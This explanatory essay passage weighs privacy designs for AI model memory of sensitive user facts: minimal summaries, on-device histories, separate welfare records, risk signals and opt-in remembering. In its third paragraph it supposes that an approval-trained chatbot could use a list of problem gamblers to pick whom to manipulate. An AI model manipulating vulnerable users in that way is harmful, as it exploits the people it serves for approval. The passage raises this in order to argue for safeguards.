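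A minimal sufficient summary of a user's choices fits this principle rather well if the only purpose is to match their tastes, but giving safe health advice also requires knowing about the penicillin allergy. The law therefore allows a company to keep welfare information but requires it to say what the information is for. That favours a short list of named facts over a complete history kept in case something turns out to matter. A company could argue that a searchable archive is the service the user wants, but this argument is weaker for users who never asked for one.

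A full history is also the record that would do the most harm if it leaked. Storing it on the user's own device reduces this risk. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) tests a system that keeps the original text on the user's machine and uses a compact version to find the right passage. The compact version of 1,000 exchanges takes about 39,000 tokens, compared with 407,000 for the original. The system isn't fully private, because a passage still leaves the device if a model elsewhere has to read it.

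A separate welfare record is much smaller, but more of what it contains is sensitive. A list of problem gamblers would be useful to anyone who wanted to sell them bets, and a chatbot trained on approval could use it to choose whom to manipulate. Keeping the record separate lets the developer keep it out of advertising, ranking and preference training. OpenAI has stated limits like these for its safety summaries, though outsiders can't easily check whether a company follows its own rules.

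A system can sometimes pass on a warning without the conversation behind it. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* describes one that OpenAI is testing with some business customers whose data it has promised not to retain. Automated checks look for risks that appear only over several interactions, and OpenAI receives a signal about the type of activity. The signal reveals less than a transcript but may be harder for the person concerned to challenge.

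Asking the user each time stores the least information, provided that the assistant discards the answer after using it. But the user has to repeat the answer, which is a small burden for an allergy and a larger one for a history of self-harm. The assistant could offer to remember the answer, but people need to understand what they are agreeing to. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) notes that users may have a limited understanding of what language models store and infer. An offer to remember "your penicillin allergy, for health questions only" is easier to understand than a general setting called "memory".
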